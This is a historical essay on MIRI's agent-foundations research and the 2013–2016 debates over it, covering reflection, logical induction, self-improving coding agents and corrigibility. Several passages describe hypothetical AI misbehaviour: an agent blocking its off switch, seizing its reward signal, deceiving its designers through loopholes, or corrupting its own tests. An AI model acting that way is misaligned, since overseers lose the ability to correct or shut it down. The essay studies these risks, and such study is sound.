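1. Take the set of all coherent assignments.
2. For each assignment Q, write down a description of it, consisting of every true claim that Q's probability for some statement lies strictly between two fractions.
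3. Match Q with all the coherent assignments that are certain of this description when they read it as a description of themselves.
4. Look for an assignment that is matched with itself. It is certain of an accurate description of its own probabilities, which is what the reflection principle requires.

The sentence W is an example of how the matching works. If Q gives W less than 30%, the description implies that W is true, so every assignment matched with Q gives W 100%. If Q gives W more than 30%, every matched assignment gives it 0%. If Q gives W exactly 30%, the description leaves W undecided, and the matched assignments can give it any value from 0% to 100%. A graph of the matched values against Q's value runs along the top, drops vertically at 30% and then runs along the bottom. It has to cross the diagonal, where the two values are equal, and does so at 30%.

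An infinite-dimensional version of a theorem by the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani guarantees such a crossing for all statements together. It requires that any mixture of two matched assignments is also matched and that the graph includes all its boundary points. Here the crossing occurs on the vertical drop, which exists only because the system cannot determine its own value exactly.

Kakutani's theorem guarantees that the assignment exists but gives no procedure for finding it. A commenter noted that no program can give every theorem of PA a probability above one half and every statement that PA refutes a probability below one half. The paper's assignment gives theorems probability 1 and refuted statements probability 0, so no program can compute it.

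A LessWrong reader noticed that the draft's main theorem was trivial as printed, because it covered only statements that do not mention P. Its statement was missing a prime mark, but the proof established the stronger claim.

### What it offered a self-modifying agent

Yudkowsky presented the result as a new approach to the Löbian obstacle. A parent that could describe its own probabilities accurately might trust a successor that used the same ones, without resorting to weaker mathematics. But he said nobody had shown whether or how this would work. Showing it would take a version that a computer could run and a step-by-step account of a self-modifying agent using it. When he and Herreshoff revised their tiling agents paper in October, they still had no version of their model that worked with the principle.

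One difficulty, already present in the draft, is that the system satisfies the reflection principle but cannot be certain that it does. It gives probability 1 to each accurate claim about its own probability for a particular statement, but Christiano told a reader that it gives probability 0 to the general claim that the principle always holds. This resembles the gap that Weaver found in ordinary theories. A parent needs the general claim before it can delegate.

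*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that a coherent system that obeys the reflection principle must give probability zero to the combined claim that it is coherent and obeys a version of the principle stated in its own language. This rules out giving the general claim even a small probability, which might have let the system assume it and reason from there. The post leaves open whether a weaker internal principle would be possible.

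*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that every coherent system obeying the principle gives probability zero to the standard models of arithmetic, in which the whole numbers are just 0, 1, 2 and so on. Such a system is certain that its probability for G is below 1 but above 0.9, above 0.99 and so on without end. No ordinary fraction fits that description, so the system is certain that there are further "whole numbers" larger than all the standard ones. An agent that reasoned this way might count a goal as achieved if it would be reached only after such a nonstandard number of steps, which means never in practice, much as an agent using Herreshoff's theories expects a contradiction that never turns up. The proof assumes that a system certain of each claim in an endless list is also certain that all of them are true together. Without that assumption,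 the system can give the standard models probability 1.

The five-and-ten problem also came back when a commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* considered an updateless agent with two options. The first pays $10 unless the sentence "you assign this sentence a probability below 10%" is true, and the second pays $5. The sentence has a probability of 10%, so the first option ought to be worth $9. The commenter found an assignment of probabilities that appeared to meet all the paper's conditions and yet made the agent certain to take the $5. Under this assignment, if the agent took the first option, the sentence would probably be true and the option would be worth less than $5. The reflection principle doesn't rule this out, because the agent never takes that option. Another commenter had met a similar problem and concluded that applying the theory to updateless agents would need new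 ideas.

### How much the result mattered

People at MIRI considered the paper a success partly because of how it came about. Yudkowsky recalled that the four had spent the workshop proving that one version of Christiano's idea after another could not work, and that on the day after the workshop was due to end, they found one that might. He thought they would have stopped at another impossibility result if they had not hoped to build a self-trusting agent. The paper also brought MIRI some attention from mathematicians. One LessWrong reader admitted never having expected the institute to produce anything scientifically noteworthy. Christiano presented the work at Harvard on 15 October, according to MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013).

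The following month, Muehlhauser used the paper as an example of how slowly theory advances when few people look for new results. He asked why nobody had described such a system until 2013, when the ideas behind it went back at least to the 1940s. He inferred that researchers who knew where to look could make other easy discoveries.

Steinhardt replied that the result was interesting but that MIRI had oversold it. He saw no reason to think that Löb's theorem would be an obstacle for a real AI. Humans predict their own future behaviour fairly well despite it, and engineers routinely prove facts about particular programs, although no method can do so for every program. Human reasoning seemed to him so far from the limits set by Gödel's and Löb's theorems that they were an odd place to start.

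Christiano agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated the significance of his result, but thought Steinhardt had missed the point of the question. People reason that their decisions are good because their beliefs correspond to reality, and no known formal framework could capture that reasoning. Christiano saw people's ability to reason this way as a reason to expect that such a framework exists. He considered his own contribution plausibly but not obviously significant.

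That modest rating fits the evidence better than Muehlhauser's. A discovery may come late because people overlooked it or because few had a use for it, and by the end of 2013 the paper had not yet helped anyone design an agent. Steinhardt's examples do not settle the matter either, because Fallenstein's point about humans and self-modification also applies to them.

### Logical induction

The most direct successor was *Logical Induction*, which Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016. They still wanted a system that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own probabilities, but no longer required it to be right from the start. Their system revises its probabilities every day as a theorem prover supplies new theorems, and a computer can calculate each day's values.

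The probabilities are prices in an imaginary market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. The traders are computer programs that run reasonably fast. A system is a *logical inductor* if no such trader can exploit it by making unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If the prices persistently failed to reflect a pattern that a fast program could detect, a trader could use that pattern to make unlimited profits.

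Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists by constructing one. Each day it computes what a large collection of traders would do at any given prices, then searches for prices at which their combined trades can gain almost nothing. A fixed-point theorem again guarantees that such prices exist. This time the search always finishes, because only finitely many statements are traded each day and approximate prices suffice.

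The 30% sentence becomes "today's price for this sentence is below 30 cents", with a new copy for each day. If the price were 29 cents, the sentence would be true, and a buyer would make 71 cents a share. At 31 cents, it would be false, and a seller would keep the 31 cents. A trader that buys below 30 cents and sells above it would get rich if the price stayed away from 30, so over time the price approaches 30 cents. The traders must change their orders gradually as the price changes, so none can exploit the exact point where the sentence switches from true to false.

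Logical inductors also satisfy an approximate form of the reflection principle. If a logical inductor's current probability for a statement is well inside some range, it assigns a probability close to 1 to that fact, and this probability approaches 1 over time. It also learns to trust its later probabilities more than its current ones. It never becomes certain that Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, but it becomes confident that PA has no proof of a contradiction shorter than a given length, even when that length grows far faster than the inductor's computing time.

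These guarantees describe long-run behavior and do not limit how long the probabilities can take to become reliable. The algorithm is also much too slow for practical use. Garrabrant and colleagues left open how such a system should judge what would follow from a false mathematical statement, which an agent has to do whenever it considers an action it will not take.

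## The 2013–2014 dispute over whether this work mattered

By the time logical induction appeared in 2016, people had been asking for years whether this kind of research would help anyone build a safe AI. Much of the argument took place in the second half of 2013. It began in June in the comments on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. In October, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser debated MIRI's strategy in person with Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei. The argument resumed online in November after Muehlhauser praised Christiano's result on probabilistic reflection. The main critics agreed that advanced AI could be dangerous but doubted that theorems about self-trusting agents were a useful response.

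### Ten billion possible designs

Jonah Sinick, a LessWrong contributor, asked why Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had modelled a self-improving AI as a series of agents that act on proofs. He said they could also have modelled it as the Chinese economy, which improves itself in a sense, or as a chess program that adjusts how it values positions based on which settings win more games. He viewed their paper much as he would view one on preventing a fall in China's GDP. He thought the work might conceivably help someone build a safe AI, but he would bet heavily on other activities, such as teaching people to reason better and spreading concern for global welfare.

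Sinick said that to defend the research, Yudkowsky had to show that his model was not just one of perhaps 10^10 roughly equally likely designs. Yudkowsky rejected outright the argument that the stakes justified research with a tiny chance of being relevant, so he needed the chance to be reasonably large.

Yudkowsky replied that a wrong guess in research can still be useful, unlike a wrong guess at a password. Programmers, for example, reuse the ideas behind old programs even though every new program is unique. He thought Sinick's reasoning implied that 60 years of AI research could not have produced anything useful. He would even have welcomed a paper about economies, if it showed how one economy could build another while all prices continued to depend on the same fixed values.

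Yudkowsky's example of a useful but unrealistic model was AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent. Its exact definition had helped people explain its flaws, such as that it would seize control of its own reward signal. He hoped someone would do the same for the tiling paper and list five important properties that its agents lacked. He also repeated that anyone who could not describe how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power was confused about chess.

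Sinick was not persuaded. He said that someone who has never spent time with children can write advice on raising them that is no use to parents. Humans were the only general intelligence anyone had seen, so his best guess was that the first general AI would also have many interacting, specialised parts and no mathematically defined utility function. The measures that keep people's goals from changing seemed to him completely different from anything MIRI's research might produce.

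He expected engineers to find the right design by experiment. In his example, the first bridge builders could choose among trillions of combinations of materials and features, but once they learned that a material was too weak for any bridge, they could rule out every combination that included it. Yudkowsky answered that some early flying machines had feathers and beaks, and did not work very well. He also wanted Sinick to read a standard AI textbook. Sinick had already asked three machine learning graduate students and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and had got the impression that no existing research programme was likely to lead to general AI.

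Yudkowsky was right that one result can apply to many designs. The Löbian obstacle affects any agent that approves its successors only by proof in a strong enough theory, whatever else the agent contains. But it may not affect other designs, and neither man had a good estimate of how many likely designs would rely on something like proof.

### Waiting for better tools

Sinick suggested in June that if nobody knows what the first general AI will look like, researchers could wait until they do. Karnofsky argued for this at the October meeting. He had criticised the institute in 2012 for neglecting AI tools, and he still thought that such tools should come first. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky says he probably expects Friendly AI to be harder than Karnofsky does, and Karnofsky denies it. Karnofsky thought a small team working from pure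 theory had almost no chance of solving the problem. He thought better tools might make it orders of magnitude easier and still leave it almost impossibly hard, so he wanted researchers to wait for a laboratory where they could experiment on a real AI. He also wanted the subject to become an academic field as large as string theory.

Yudkowsky doubted there would be time. He could not picture a world where everyone knew how to build a Friendly AI but nobody had known how to build an ordinary AI five years earlier.

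Fallenstein had given a similar answer in August, in the interview with Muehlhauser that MIRI published. Fallenstein conceded that the work was unusually risky, and that a researcher who wanted to avoid dead ends would choose a problem closer to what people already know. But Fallenstein argued that if researchers waited until they understood how general AI would work, they might have too little time left before an intelligence explosion. Fallenstein did not expect anyone to put the current theorems directly into an AI, and hoped instead for insights that would lead to others.

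Muehlhauser asked whether such a long chain had ever worked. He mentioned Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved about a decade after mathematicians found a promising line of attack, but noted that keeping an AI's goals stable was a much vaguer problem. Fallenstein suggested psychology, where researchers set out to explain the human mind and began by training rats to press levers. These examples show that indirect research sometimes succeeds, but they leave out the many lines of research that failed, so they are weak evidence of how often it does.

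### People and ordinary programs manage without it

Steinhardt was more sympathetic than Sinick. In June he called MIRI's model of general AI mostly reasonable, and he thought it made sense for researchers with different hunches to pursue them. But he objected to treating self-modification as a special topic, since any program that learns is modifying itself. He doubted that an AI needed to prove its changes safe, or that it could. He expected most of MIRI's current problems to be solved as a by-product of more fundamental work that any AI would require.

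In November he made the two comparisons described in the previous section, that people predict their own behaviour fairly well despite Löb's theorem, and that engineers prove facts about particular programs although no method works for all programs. A reader who studied the theory of programming languages objected to the second comparison. The reader wrote that undecidable problems came up all the time in that field, and that researchers coped by designing languages and methods in which such problems could not arise.

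Steinhardt thought a self-modifying AI could cope in the same way. He imagined a program that, to replace the routine that chooses its actions, must show that from some point on the new routine will always have achieved more utility than the old one would have. No general method is likely to settle this for every routine, but the program can restrict itself to routines it can analyse. It could, for example, sort the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups, list every move between groups that might be possible, and check the resulting diagram. Or it could require a proof that each proposed change is safe.

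Fallenstein replied that MIRI's work started from this last rule, and that the Löbian obstacle had nothing to do with undecidability. Steinhardt was confident in his program because it would accept only changes that it had proved safe. The program would need to trust its successor for the same reason, but Löb's theorem prevents it from doing so. Checking the successor's behaviour in detail would not be enough, because in a line of a million AIs, each smarter than the one before, the first cannot understand how the last one works. It can only argue that each AI is safe because the one before it builds only safe AIs.

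Fallenstein asked Steinhardt to imagine a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain that tries to become superintelligent through billions of mostly small changes while keeping his values. Fallenstein thought the emulation would probably end up with different values or stop working, unless it thought hard about how certain it had to be before each change, in which case it would make far fewer than a billion. Formally verified proof was the only way Fallenstein knew to become certain enough. Fallenstein would have considered the obstacle less important if given a convincing argument that the emulation could succeed by ordinary human reasoning.

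Steinhardt didn't think this described their disagreement well. When Fallenstein tried again, Steinhardt agreed, with some hedging, that he expected there to be a way of reasoning that was more like a person's than a theorem prover's, safe enough for an AI to use on itself, and not hindered by Löb's theorem. His main complaint was that MIRI had no concrete example of a system that would run into the obstacle, while everything he had seen in AI and program verification suggested that systems would not. Fallenstein could offer only simplified models, because nobody could yet describe a real general AI.

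Another commenter did suggest a concrete case. An AI bakes cakes inside a box with a red button that kills a puppy when pressed. A safety module, assumed to be bug-free, vetoes any action with a non-negligible chance of pressing the button. The designers then let the AI rewrite its own code, subject to the same veto. The commenter asked whether the module would really reject a change that replaced a slow sorting routine with a faster one.

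The safety module can approve the new routine without trusting its own judgement in general, if its rule allows any change that leaves the AI's behaviour the same. It could check that the old and new routines always return the same list. Replacing the safety module itself with a cleverer one is much harder, because the new module is meant to reach conclusions that the old one could not. MIRI was worried about this second case.

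### Whether tests would carry over

Steinhardt had proposed in June using martingales to obtain statistical guarantees. Yudkowsky could not see where the basic statistical guarantee would come from. In October he explained that after 1,000 successful draws from a barrel, he would trust the next draw to have less than a one in 1,000 chance of failing, provided that every draw was independent and came from the same barrel. He thought a superintelligence would face situations that nobody had been able to test, and he compared this to drawing from a different barrel.

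Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that works to produce smiles. At first it can do so only by making people happy, so it passes 10,000 tests. Once it is powerful enough, it covers the universe in tiny smiling faces. Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible. Steinhardt argued that the world changes all the time, so a program that brittle would have failed long before it became powerful. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would understand the difference between happiness and a smiling face, and that the programmers had misunderstood what it was trying to do.

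This rested on a difference between beliefs and goals. If an AI believes that objects fall upwards, its predictions will soon fail, and the parts of the system that still work correctly can notice the mistake. If a tenth of its utility function changes, no observation will reveal the error to the rest of the system. Steinhardt's point about a changing world is therefore a good reason to expect capable AIs to have accurate beliefs, but a weaker reason to expect them to have the goals their makers intended.

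Steinhardt asked whether an AI could learn its goals the way it learns facts. Its designers would write a rule for working out what people want, which he and Yudkowsky called a meta-utility function, and a mistake about people's wishes would then be like any other factual mistake. Yudkowsky agreed that such a rule was necessary, but he guessed that getting it right was only 10 per cent of the work and that the other 90 per cent was building the rest of the AI so that the rule kept working as the AI improved itself.

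He wanted the AI to reason about the outside world with probabilities rather than prove theorems about it. A proof might show that the AI could expect each rewrite to improve this reasoning, without adding a new chance of error each time. Steinhardt agreed that making a superintelligence safe would take far more work than making a Mars rover safe, but he did not think all the extra work should be formal proof.

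### "Not a big obstacle to AI"

The meeting also uncovered a misunderstanding. Yudkowsky said that the Löbian obstacle was "not a big obstacle to AI". He thought it might have a simple solution that nobody had thought of, or that a real AI might use a method in which it never came up. He valued it because it was precise enough for other people to work on, and he had found very few such problems. He considered it sad but plausible that all the work on it would turn out to have taught nobody anything about how an agent can reason about itself.

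Steinhardt had heard Yudkowsky say this several times and had taken him to mean that the obstacle was minor and that every project would have to overcome it. He now said that he agreed with Yudkowsky more than he had thought. However, he later added a note to the transcript explaining that his remarks about the obstacle were attempts to understand Yudkowsky and did not reflect his own beliefs.

If the Löbian obstacle was attractive mainly because it was precise, MIRI had to consider whether a more important problem could be made equally precise. Steinhardt was much more excited about how an AI with unlimited computing power could learn someone else's utility function. Yudkowsky thought there were many such problems, but he could not state any of them as precisely as the Löbian obstacle.

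One problem he tried to state was how to build an agent that would let people switch it off. Steinhardt suggested a program that stops whenever a certain input changes from 0 to 1. Yudkowsky objected that this was a fact about the machine, not about the agent running on it. An agent that wants to stack red blocks as high as possible cannot stack any after it stops, so if it sees someone reaching for the button, it will put its hand in the way. Steinhardt came to see the difficulty but thought researchers had to solve several other problems before they could make progress on it.

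They also disagreed about how much MIRI had to do before academics would help. Steinhardt and Amodei thought a description in plain English was enough, because academics are trained to turn such descriptions into mathematics. Yudkowsky thought MIRI had to solve between 50 and 80 per cent of a problem first. In a follow-up conversation in January, summarised in MIRI (2014), Steinhardt told Muehlhauser that differences in culture and communication were perhaps the bigger barrier. He would have introduced the subject by pointing to the growing use of autonomous systems and the harm that badly engineered ones could do. Muehlhauser had once drafted an article that took this approach, but some people had not been excited by it.

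### Christiano's middle view

Christiano thought Muehlhauser had overstated his result, but he defended the question behind it, which was how to formalise people's trust in decisions based on true beliefs. He also thought Steinhardt's comparison with program verification was a little unfair. For programs that search for proofs, simple arguments like Gödel's already show that the desired kind of guarantee cannot be proved, and most interesting ways of reasoning are harder to analyse than a proof search. Christiano would have been happy with justified beliefs about such programs in place of proofs, including beliefs based on experience, but he thought there were things here that nobody understood.

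A critic answered that people predict their own behaviour by rough extrapolation, and that an AI could do the same without worrying about Löb's theorem. This is a reasonable guess about how an AI might work, but it doesn't explain why the extrapolation would be reliable enough for an agent that is redesigning itself. Fallenstein had asked the same question about the emulation.

Steinhardt and Christiano also discussed MIRI's other work. Steinhardt was not surprised that MIRI could easily prove new theorems about cooperation between programs, since it had invented that form of decision theory and nobody else studied it. He compared this to inventing mathematical objects and working out their properties, which he had done as a hobby at school. Christiano accepted that the cooperation results concerned a toy problem on which people should expect fast progress. He called updateless decision theory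 a clear step forward on a "very idiosyncratic problem" that might still be worth solving. He expected MIRI to make headway if it could recruit, because there were so many plausibly important problems and so few people working on them.

Another commenter argued that specialists in AI and automated proof had mostly ignored the Löbian obstacle or denied that it mattered, and that the most likely explanation was that MIRI had overrated it. Someone replying on MIRI's behalf said that MIRI had not tried very hard to reach these specialists and had not yet published on the obstacle in a journal or at a conference. MIRI did not expect them to be very interested, because it thought strongly self-modifying systems were at least 15 years away. A computer scientist in the same discussion favored waiting a decade or two before judging the work.

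Christiano's view is easier to defend than Yudkowsky's or Steinhardt's because it does not depend on a forecast of how people will build AI. For the same reason, it gives little guidance to a donor choosing between this research and something else.

### Where they really differed

Both sides expected a real AI to reason with probabilities, and both accepted that the Löbian obstacle might never affect one. MIRI published a summary of the remaining disagreements from the October meeting. Steinhardt wrote the first version, and Yudkowsky supplied his own wording where he felt that Steinhardt had expressed his views poorly. These were some of the main points:

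| Question | Critics | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Can statistical methods make an advanced AI safe? | Steinhardt: they can be very robust, and logical methods are unlikely to scale up | Not if they rely only on the AI having behaved well so far |
| When should people tackle the hardest problems? | Karnofsky: later, with the help of more advanced AI tools | Now, because there may be no time later |
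| Could someone build an AI that only answers questions? | Steinhardt and Amodei: fairly plausible | Really hard |
| Will AI below human level do much to shape later AI? | Steinhardt: no | A very powerful AI will come from an AI that deliberately improves itself |
| Would academics do good work on the subject? | Karnofsky: yes, if someone can get them to take it up | Many different things prevent them |

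The first four answers depend largely on how much people can learn from weak AI systems before strong ones arrive, which nobody could settle with a theorem in 2013.

On the third question, events have favoured Steinhardt and Amodei. Yudkowsky thought that a question-answering AI without goals would take 50 years longer to develop than a Friendly AI. Language models now answer questions in ordinary English, and nobody had to solve Friendly AI first, although people still disagree about whether these models have goals. The models are also neural networks. Yudkowsky believed in October 2013 that neural networks had "lost", but Steinhardt told him at the time that they were the hottest thing in the field.

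### Programs that rewrite themselves without proofs

Programs that improve their own code now exist, and they do not prove that their changes are safe. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) takes its name from Schmidhuber's design but replaces his proofs with tests. It starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write software. The agent produces a modified version of itself, which the system tests on programming tasks and stores in an archive. The system then repeats the process with another version from the archive, favouring those with high scores. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that this raised the share of tasks solved from 14 to 38 per cent on the training set and from 14 to 31 per cent on the full set.

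In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed routine written by people determines what the agent tries to improve. Zhang and colleagues removed this restriction by merging the part that does the task and the part that proposes changes into a single program, a "hyperagent", which can rewrite both. After 80 rounds it did about as well at coding as the earlier system. In other experiments it learned to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers and was right 71 per cent of the time on new papers. The starting version scored zero, partly because it gave its answers in the wrong format.

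The hyperagents also learned to write the scoring rules used to train a simulated four-legged robot. They practised on making the robot walk forward, and were then tested on making it raise its body as high as possible. In the test, they nearly always wrote rules that taught it to jump. When the researchers stopped the system from rewriting the part that proposes changes, it made much less progress on both tasks.

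These results support Steinhardt's view that a program can usefully modify itself without proving anything about its successors. They are also consistent with Muehlhauser's statement in October 2013 that the quickest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge" of machine learning and other methods. He and Yudkowsky were concerned with whether an AI built that way would keep the goals its makers intended.

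The experiments do not test that. The language model inside the hyperagent never changed, and in the main experiments people fixed both the tests and the rule for choosing which version to modify next. The program therefore could not corrupt the standard by which it was judged, and a bad change led only to a low score. *Hyperagents* says that the results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) report that builders of self-improving agents have given up the Gödel machine's guarantees for statistical estimates, and that even the most sophisticated systems still need tests and standards that people supply.

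The runs also lasted only 80 to 100 rounds, so researchers could easily miss a small risk per rewrite that would add up over the billions of rewrites Fallenstein had in mind. A stronger system that designed its own tests would have to judge whether the tests still measured what its makers wanted, which it could not learn from a high score on them.

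## The 2014 technical agenda and its results

When Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser debated MIRI's strategy with their critics in October 2013, MIRI still had not published a full list of the problems it wanted to solve. Muehlhauser had suggested one in April 2011, when the institute hired him as an intern. In *Proposal for “Open Problems in Friendly AI”*, Muehlhauser (2012) wrote that people who came to care about the subject usually asked first what the technical research agenda was, and that the institute had not yet explained much of it. He wanted Yudkowsky to spend a month describing the problems on LessWrong, after which a team of about ten would turn the posts into an academic document. He budgeted two months of Yudkowsky's time, 150 hours of his own and $40,000.

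Muehlhauser thought much of the agenda should stay secret, for the same reasons people might keep the DNA of an engineered virus secret. His five examples of problems that were safe to publish included deriving a utility function from realistic models of how humans decide and estimating how fast an AI could improve itself, but not decision theory or the Löbian obstacle.

On 29 April 2013, MIRI released the first item in the series, Yudkowsky's 93-page report "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics". People disagreed about how quickly an AI could improve itself, and Yudkowsky suggested that each side state its view as a curve of how much an AI gains from each further investment in its own intelligence. Historical evidence could then rule out some of the curves. The draft on tiling agents followed in June. In October, according to Open Philanthropy's transcript of the strategy meeting, Yudkowsky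 said he needed to describe a batch of other problems as quickly as possible, perhaps writing the first draft on Facebook.

Soares and Fallenstein, who had both attended the workshops, wrote the fuller list. MIRI announced it on 23 December 2014 in *Our new technical research agenda overview*.

### Six topics

*Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) began with three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying good goals, and ensuring the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. Soares and Fallenstein called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They chose six topics on which they thought researchers could make progress immediately.

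| Topic | Main question | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world models | How can an agent learn about a world that contains the agent? | Criticism of AIXI; the naturalistic principle |
| Decision theory | What would happen if a fixed program chose differently? | Timeless and updateless decision theory; cooperation between programs |
| Logical uncertainty | How likely is a mathematical statement that the agent has not worked out? | Dai's "mathematical intuition"; probabilistic reflection |
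| Vingean reflection | How can an agent trust a successor smarter than itself? | The tiling agents paper |
| Corrigibility | How can people correct an agent that has reasons to resist? | Mostly new |
| Value learning | How can an agent learn what its operators want? | New as a technical topic, though Yudkowsky had written about extrapolating human wishes in 2004 |

The first topic starts from Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction. In it, a predictor sees an environment one bit at a time and guesses the next bit. The environment can be any computer program, and the predictor gives more weight to simpler programs. The theory assumes that the predictor is outside the environment. A real agent should consider only worlds that contain it, but nobody knew how to define that set of worlds or which of them counted as simple.

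Goals about the world are also hard to specify. Suppose designers want an agent to make as much diamond as possible, and they define diamond as a certain arrangement of atoms. They need a way to find the atoms in the agent's model of the world, which may be a long computer program. If the agent then discovers that quantum physics describes the world better, its new model may contain nothing that exactly matches the designers' idea of an atom.

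Corrigibility had come up at the October meeting, when Yudkowsky and Steinhardt discussed an agent that would block its own off switch. Soares and Fallenstein turned this into the "shutdown problem" of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button but has no incentive to prevent or cause the press. If finishing its work is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth nothing, it will try to prevent the press. If shutting down is worth 20, it will press the button itself. Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference, which means designing the utility function so that the agent does not care whether anyone presses the button. Soares and Fallenstein considered this only a partial solution.

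They also explained why two simpler remedies fail. If designers penalise deception, a clever agent will look for ways to mislead people that fall outside the definition of deception. If designers make the agent uncertain about its values, it will let people teach it but still resist changes to the rule by which it learns.

An agent that understands its makers' intentions may not share them. Soares and Fallenstein pointed out that people know why natural selection made sex pleasurable but still use contraception. Designers therefore need an agent that both works out what its operators want and pursues it. Training examples help, but they can fit several interpretations of what the operators want. An agent that learns from pictures of happy people may conclude that its operators value human-shaped machines that imitate happiness. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the agent to notice which differences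 its examples had not covered and ask about them.

MIRI's page *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, which shares its title with Soares and Fallenstein's revised agenda, lists a supporting paper from 2015 for each topic. "Agent foundations" became the usual name for this kind of research.

### Why theory should come first

Soares and Fallenstein thought that testing alone could not make a superintelligence safe. They described a 2002 experiment in which a program searching for a circuit to produce an oscillating signal used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the parts its designers considered relevant would not have revealed this possibility.

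*Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* argued that before trusting a smarter-than-human system, researchers should understand exactly what problem it was meant to solve and why its methods would solve it. It argued that they could start on the first question immediately, but that the second had to wait until somebody had a design.

Like Yudkowsky, Soares and Fallenstein used chess as their example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each of a machine's steps follows necessarily from the one before, unlike the moves in a game. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible continuations. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers could see from the description what their shortcuts had to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein hoped to provide a similar description of intelligence in general.

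They answered several objections:

- *Ordinary AI research will produce the theory anyway.* It might, but engineers often build things before anyone understands them. Causal reasoning, for example, might be good enough to create a superintelligence without being good enough to align one.
- *AI systems could do the research.* People must first understand a task well enough to hand it over. They certainly cannot delegate corrigibility to an agent with a reason to deceive them.
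- *The work sounds like general AI research.* Soares and Fallenstein accepted that it might help people build any kind of intelligent system, but thought it would help much more with aligned ones.
- *It may turn out to be irrelevant.* They called this "a hazard of any attempt to do work in advance", and thought it worse to leave all the theory to the last minute.

They also left out useful subjects that already had enough researchers, such as program verification.

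The chess example only partly supports Soares and Fallenstein's case. The rules of chess were known before Shannon described how to play it, whereas much of the agenda was still trying to state the problem. The argument for starting early also supports many other kinds of research, including the experiments that Goertzel and Steinhardt preferred. Soares and Fallenstein chose problems partly because people could make immediate progress on them, which is a sensible way to begin but does not show that safety depends on those problems.

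### Three kinds of blackmail

The supporting paper on decision theory, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, calls for a procedure, practical or not, that takes a description of a world and an agent in it and identifies the best thing the agent can do. Soares and Fallenstein used three blackmail stories to show that neither standard theory provides such a procedure. In each story, an honest researcher can predict a wealthy AI's behavior perfectly from its source code.

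In the first story, the AI thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that will cost it $150 million. The researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts whether the AI would pay $100 million if it received a certain message. She sends the message if there is no scandal and it would pay, or if there is a scandal and it would refuse. The message explains all this and asks for the money.

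An EDT agent pays, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. It therefore gets the message, and loses $100 million, in the 99.6 per cent of cases without a scandal. The expected losses are:

Pay: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million

Refuse: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

A CDT agent refuses, since paying cannot affect the scandal. According to Soares and Fallenstein, the usual defence of EDT, which relies on the agent's self-knowledge, does not cover this case.

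In the second story, the researcher exploits a CDT agent. She can release a computer virus that will cost both her and the AI at least $150 million unless the AI pays her $100 million within a day. She will release it only if she is confident that the AI will pay. Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays to avoid the larger loss. She predicts this, so she releases it. An agent that chooses a policy in advance, as Dai proposed, compares always paying with never paying, and refuses to pay because she won't release the virus if she expects a refusal.

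In the third story, even a CDT agent that chooses whole policies leaves itself open to blackmail. The researcher has already copied the AI's original code, and the AI can rewrite itself before she decides whether to release the virus. The AI would do well to commit to refusing to pay, because she could predict that commitment from the original code. But a CDT agent treats her prediction as fixed. If she expects it to pay, committing to refuse will cost it $150 million instead of $100 million, and if she expects it to refuse, committing gains nothing. It therefore doesn't commit, and in some versions it would pay up to $49 million to stop someone from installing the commitment.

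Soares and Fallenstein argued against relying on an AI to repair its own decision theory. A self-modifying CDT agent never fixes its handling of predictions made from its earlier code, such as the six o'clock prediction in Newcomb's problem. To refuse in the third story, an agent has to suppose that its decision procedure gives a different output everywhere, including in the researcher's prediction. Dai's theory combined this idea with choosing policies. Soares and Fallenstein noted that the philosopher David Gauthier had recommended choosing policies in 1994, and that another philosopher, Wolfgang Spohn, had independently arrived at the other idea.

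Turning the idea into a definition was harder. Suppose an opponent copies the agent's move 80 per cent of the time and makes the opposite move otherwise. A person can draw a graph in which the opponent's move depends on the agent's algorithm and a random event, but nobody had a method for deriving that graph from a description of the world's molecules. Searching for proofs instead had the faults that Slepnev and Benson-Tilsen had explored. Soares and Fallenstein admitted that logical counterfactuals might have no satisfactory definition. In that case, designers could ask an AI to find the decision theory that humans would have wanted, but they would still have to trust how the AI chose it.

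The stories show that agents who follow particular rules lose money against particular opponents. They would not persuade Schwarz, who later objected that a person who has already received a threat should pay if paying leaves them better off than refusing.

### The 2016 review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation run by staff of GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, tried to find out how good this research was. Its executive director, Karnofsky, had four technical advisers, Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Christopher Olah. Three of them had already taken part in the disputes of 2013. Open Philanthropy also hired seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers.

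MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months:

| Subject | Reviewers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem prover that reasons about its own proofs | Two advisers, one outsider | Technically impressive |
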